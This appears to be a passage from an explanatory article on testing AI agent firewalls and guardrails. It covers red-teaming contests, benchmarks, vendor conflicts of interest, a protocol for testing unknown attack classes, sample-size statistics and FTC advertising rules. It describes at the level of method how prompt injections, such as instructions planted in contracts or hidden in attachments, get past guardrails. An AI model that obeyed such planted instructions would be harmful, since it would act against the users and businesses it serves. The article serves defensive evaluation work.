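Skilled attackers succeeded more reliably than those low rates suggest. Players elicited all 44 of the contest's forbidden behaviours from every model. Each of the top five players recorded 924 distinct successes, which is 44 times 21, so each may have elicited every behaviour from 21 of the 22 models.

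The UK institute helped fund the contest and decided appeals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models were among the targets, co-sponsored it and received the full set of attacks. Government judges make it less likely that the sponsors influenced the scores. But the developers of seven models asked for those models to be kept anonymous, so their customers can't use the results.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later Gray Swan contest in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were particularly likely to beat the weaker ones too, and some families of attack worked across many models and situations. A tester has to count each such family as one class, however many versions people submit.

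Both contests tested models rather than firewalls. They could easily include firewalls, but players who earn money for each success have good reason to reuse an attack that works. To test unknown attacks, the prizes would need to reward players for looking for a different attack each time.

### What exists for firewalls

The *AgentShield Benchmark* tests firewalls directly, with 537 cases in eight categories. It also offers a commit-and-reveal procedure for vendors who don't want to hand over their product. The vendor first submits a hash of its model, a short code calculated from the model file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes. The organisers then reveal a random number that selects the test cases. The vendor runs those cases on its own computers and submits a signed record of the results for the organisers to verify.

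The order of the steps prevents the vendor from adjusting its model after learning which cases it will face, but it doesn't make the cases new. AgentShield is an open benchmark, so a vendor could prepare for all 537 cases before submitting the hash. A signature shows who submitted the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the committed model produced the answers. To confirm that, somebody independent would have to watch the run or repeat it.

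A buyer also needs more than the leaderboard's overall score. The second-place product blocked 24 of 65 legitimate requests but still scored 87.6 out of 100 after a penalty for false positives.

Commercial laboratories began testing AI firewalls in 2026. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a test plan written to follow AMTSO's standard, and testing began on 4 April, according to AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). The plan has 24 hostile scenarios and eight that test for false positives, and SecureIQLab stresses that no vendor designed the criteria. But SecureIQLab published the hostile scenarios in advance and tied them to OWASP's list for language-model applications, so the test mainly measures protection against known attack classes. One scenario covers unsafe tool use, but the plan excludes standalone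 firewalls for agents. Another testing company, NSS Labs, announced its own programme for AI protection systems in March 2026.

Results can vary a lot even when the same laboratory tests the same product. The security company F5 (2026) announced that its AI Guardrails product had blocked 19,356 of 19,679 hostile inputs in a SecureIQLab test, including 99.33% of prompt injections. In a second SecureIQLab test, with the product added to F5's web firewall, the combination blocked 95% of prompt injections, so the share that got through was about seven times as high. The second test used far fewer attacks and a different setup, either of which could explain the difference. F5 calls both tests independent but doesn't say who paid for them. SecureIQLab has paid for at least some of its own work, including a 2025 test of cloud firewalls.

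### When the maker of one product runs the test

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares DKnownAI Guard with products from Amazon, Microsoft and Lakera. Employees of Beijing Caizhi Tech, the Chinese company behind DKnownAI Guard, ran the comparison, and their own product ranked first. It caught 96.5% of harmful inputs and allowed 90.4% of harmless ones.

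The team sampled 1,018 inputs that eight public datasets had labelled harmful, reviewed the labels, and decided that 166 of the inputs were harmless. DKnownAI Guard allowed 150 of these, and Amazon's product came second with 149 (89.8%). Changing the label of a single input could have removed that lead. On the 852 inputs that stayed harmful, DKnownAI Guard led Lakera by about ten inputs.

Li and colleagues also decided what counted as blocking. They counted Microsoft's product as blocking an input if it reported even the lowest level of harm, but Lakera's only if it was highly confident. A stricter threshold for Microsoft would have lowered its false positive rate and perhaps also the share of attacks it caught. The problem is that a team with a stake in the result made several judgements on which a narrow win depended, and nobody else checked them. None of this shows that the team favoured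 its own product.

Making a test adaptive doesn't remove a vendor's conflict of interest. NEAR AI's *AI Agents Have a Security Problem. We're Fixing It* (2026) introduced AttackBench, in which language models revise their attacks after each attempt. NEAR AI launched the benchmark with the security company FailSafe and reported that IronClaw, its own agent software, had the fewest violations. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, who don't sell IronClaw, it did no better overall than its competitor Nanobot.

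### A protocol for testing unknown attacks

Suppose the vendor of the bill-paying agent's firewall wants to claim that version 2.3 also protects against attacks outside its 60 classes. It hires a laboratory, and both publish the terms before the test, including who is paying and the laboratory's commitment to publish the result whatever it is.

The laboratory first fixes the version of the firewall it will test. It obtains version 2.3 the way a customer would, to guard against receiving a copy specially prepared for testing, and records a hash of the software, rules and settings. If the firewall is a hosted service, the vendor keeps a separate copy running, and an auditor checks it at the beginning and end of the test. The laboratory also fixes the agent's model and tools, because a different model may be vulnerable to different attacks.

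The next step is to write a threat model, which sets out what the attacker can do and which outcomes count as a successful attack. For example, the attacker might be able to send emails and edit public web pages but not log in to the company's network. A successful attack might be one that sends money to an unapproved account or a bank statement outside the company. Defining success by outcomes lets the laboratory recognise a successful attack even if it fits no catalogue entry.

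After the freeze, outside teams devise new attack classes. They work separately and don't use the vendor's products in their other work. They may read the published catalogues, since real attackers can too. Experts who haven't seen any results decide which proposals are new and merge those that use the same weakness. Before testing the firewall, the teams try each class on the agent without it and drop those that never work.

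Outsiders can find weaknesses in a detector by testing it on a kind of work its builders didn't have in mind. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven existing detectors on legal contracts containing planted instructions and found none of them usable. Some flagged nearly every contract, and others flagged almost none. No detector was clearly better than a simple set of pattern rules.

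The laboratory first runs attacks that the teams wrote without access to the firewall. It then lets the teams see how the firewall responds and revise their attacks, up to a limit announced in advance, say 200 attempts per class. A class counts as getting through if any attempt achieves its goal. The laboratory reports the two phases separately and gives the number of attempts before each success, so a buyer can compare that number with how many attempts a real attacker could make.

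Testers also run every attack on the same agent with the firewall switched off. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for robots and other agents that act in physical settings. It tests different guardrails on the same agent and counts separately how often a harmful instruction passes the guardrail and how often it leads to harm. These counts can differ because the agent may fail to carry out an instruction that the guardrail missed.

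The laboratory also needs to compare results on ordinary work with and without the firewall. According to *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a guardrail's share of the refusals in a test isn't fixed, whether those refusals are useful or wrongful. If the agent fails to pay an honest bill, the laboratory has to check whether it also fails without the firewall. The honest tasks should resemble the customer's work and include clean copies of the documents used in attacks. In the contract study, a detector's score for a document with a planted instruction depended strongly on its score for the clean copy. Without clean copies, a tester could think the detector had found an attack when it had flagged the document for its legal language.

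After the test, the laboratory publishes every attack class that got through. It can give the vendor the details first and wait a few weeks before releasing them, but it should publish the number of failures immediately, with the vendor's comments beside it.

The firewall needs a retest with new attack classes after any change. In AV-Comparatives' *Vendors' reaction to undetected malware samples*, for example, the laboratory sent vendors the malware their products had missed, and 100 days later many of the products detected everything in that test set. Customers were better protected against those files, but the 100% score no longer measured how well the products handled unfamiliar malware. The vendor of the bill-paying firewall can keep the old classes as a regression test.

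### How many new classes does the test need?

The zero-failure formula works for classes as well as for single attempts. If a firewall lets through more than 10% of new classes, the chance that it blocks all of 29 independent new classes is below 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. Blocking all 29 therefore supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most 10% of such classes get through. A limit of 1% requires 299 classes with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

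| Highest share of new classes that get through | Classes needed with no failures | Classes needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The laboratory has to choose the number of classes before it begins. If it could keep adding classes after each failure until the result looked good enough, the 95% would no longer hold.

New attack classes are much scarcer than attack attempts. ATLAS has recently grown by about six entries a month. At that rate, MITRE would take about five months to add 29 entries and over four years to add 299. Many additions only subdivide existing entries, so new classes would appear even more slowly. All of ATLAS had 178 techniques and sub-techniques in August 2026, well short of the 299 needed for the 1% claim. Hired teams may invent classes faster than MITRE documents them, but a laboratory would struggle to find 29 that were really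 independent.

Independence is hard to achieve because attackers learn from the same papers and competitions. If three teams each hide an instruction in a different type of file, all three attacks will succeed against a firewall that doesn't inspect attachments and fail against one that removes every attachment. Either way, the laboratory learns only how the firewall handles attachments. Recruiting teams with different backgrounds helps, but nobody can prove that their ideas are independent.

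The claim is also limited because "such classes" means only those that similar teams would devise in the same time, with the same tools and under the same threat model. It gives every class equal weight, however often criminals use it. It doesn't cover attacks by a government agency with a year to prepare, or attacks that become possible when the agent gets a new tool. A 10% limit is still risky if an attacker can keep inventing classes. Someone who tries ten independent new classes against a firewall that lets through 10% of them has about a 65% chance of finding one that works.

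If a firewall relies on a permission policy, its vendor can support a stronger claim by having the laboratory check whether the policy covers every tool, field and route by which money or data could leave. This check doesn't require a sample of new attack classes, although outside teams may still find a route that everyone else overlooked.

### Cost, secrecy and licences

Most of the money for this testing would go on finding the attack classes, and a vendor could object to the cost, particularly for a small open-source project. If finding each class took an expert two weeks, 29 classes would take one person a little over a year and 299 would take eleven and a half years. The attempts needn't be expensive. Gray Swan's contest paid $171,800 in prizes for 1.8 million attempts, or about ten cents each, excluding staff and computing. At 200 attempts per class, 29 classes would need 5,800 adaptive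 attempts.

Vendors could share this cost by freezing their products on the same day and having them tested against the same new attack classes. Public bodies could also pay, since the results would help every buyer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists a study of this general kind among its publications. *On Guardrail Models Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* evaluated 15 guardrail models. A smaller test may be enough for a product that protects only small payments, if the vendor also makes a more limited claim.

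If the laboratory publishes its attacks before the test, vendors can train on them. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a comparison of 15 guardrail models by the maker of one of them, reports that training data overlapped with one public test set by at least 27.1% and with another by at least 21.3%. But if the laboratory never publishes its attacks, outsiders can't check whether they were new, fair or correctly scored.

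Commit-and-reveal can help if the laboratory also commits to its initial attacks. It publishes a hash of them before the test and releases the attacks afterwards, so anyone can confirm that it didn't replace them after seeing the results. The laboratory develops the adaptive attacks during the test, so it can't commit to them beforehand and has to keep full records of them instead. Once the attacks are released, their classes are no longer unknown, so each class can be used for only one round. If the vendor hosts the firewall, it can read the attacks in its own logs, and the auditor has to make sure that the vendor doesn't use them to change the frozen copy during the test.

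Some security products also have licence terms that restrict testing or the publication of results. The security company Sophos has called on other vendors to remove such "arbitrary and excessive restrictions". A large customer can insist on the right to test before signing a contract. A laboratory can list the vendors that refused permission, so readers know why those results are missing.

### What US advertising law requires

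The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising in the United States, requires vendors to have a reasonable basis for any objective claim about a product before they make it. This applies whether or not a laboratory tests the product. If an advertisement refers to a particular level of proof, such as "tests show", the vendor must have at least that level of proof.

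In 2025, the FTC applied this rule to Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent tests found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and its developers had trained it mainly on academic writing. The settlement prohibits Workado from making claims about the detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. A firewall vendor makes the same kind of mistake if it tests only listed attacks but advertises protection against all attacks.

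In an earlier case, from 2024, the FTC accused Evolv Technologies of making false claims about how well its AI-powered scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless belongings. According to the complaint, the scanners at one school missed a knife that was later used in a stabbing. Evolv also settled.

Neither case concerned an agent firewall, and the FTC hasn't specified how many attack classes would be enough. The evidence a vendor needs depends on what its advertisement leads customers to believe. A clean test on 29 new classes could support an advertisement that gives that number and the test conditions, but not the much broader claim that the product "stops unknown attacks."
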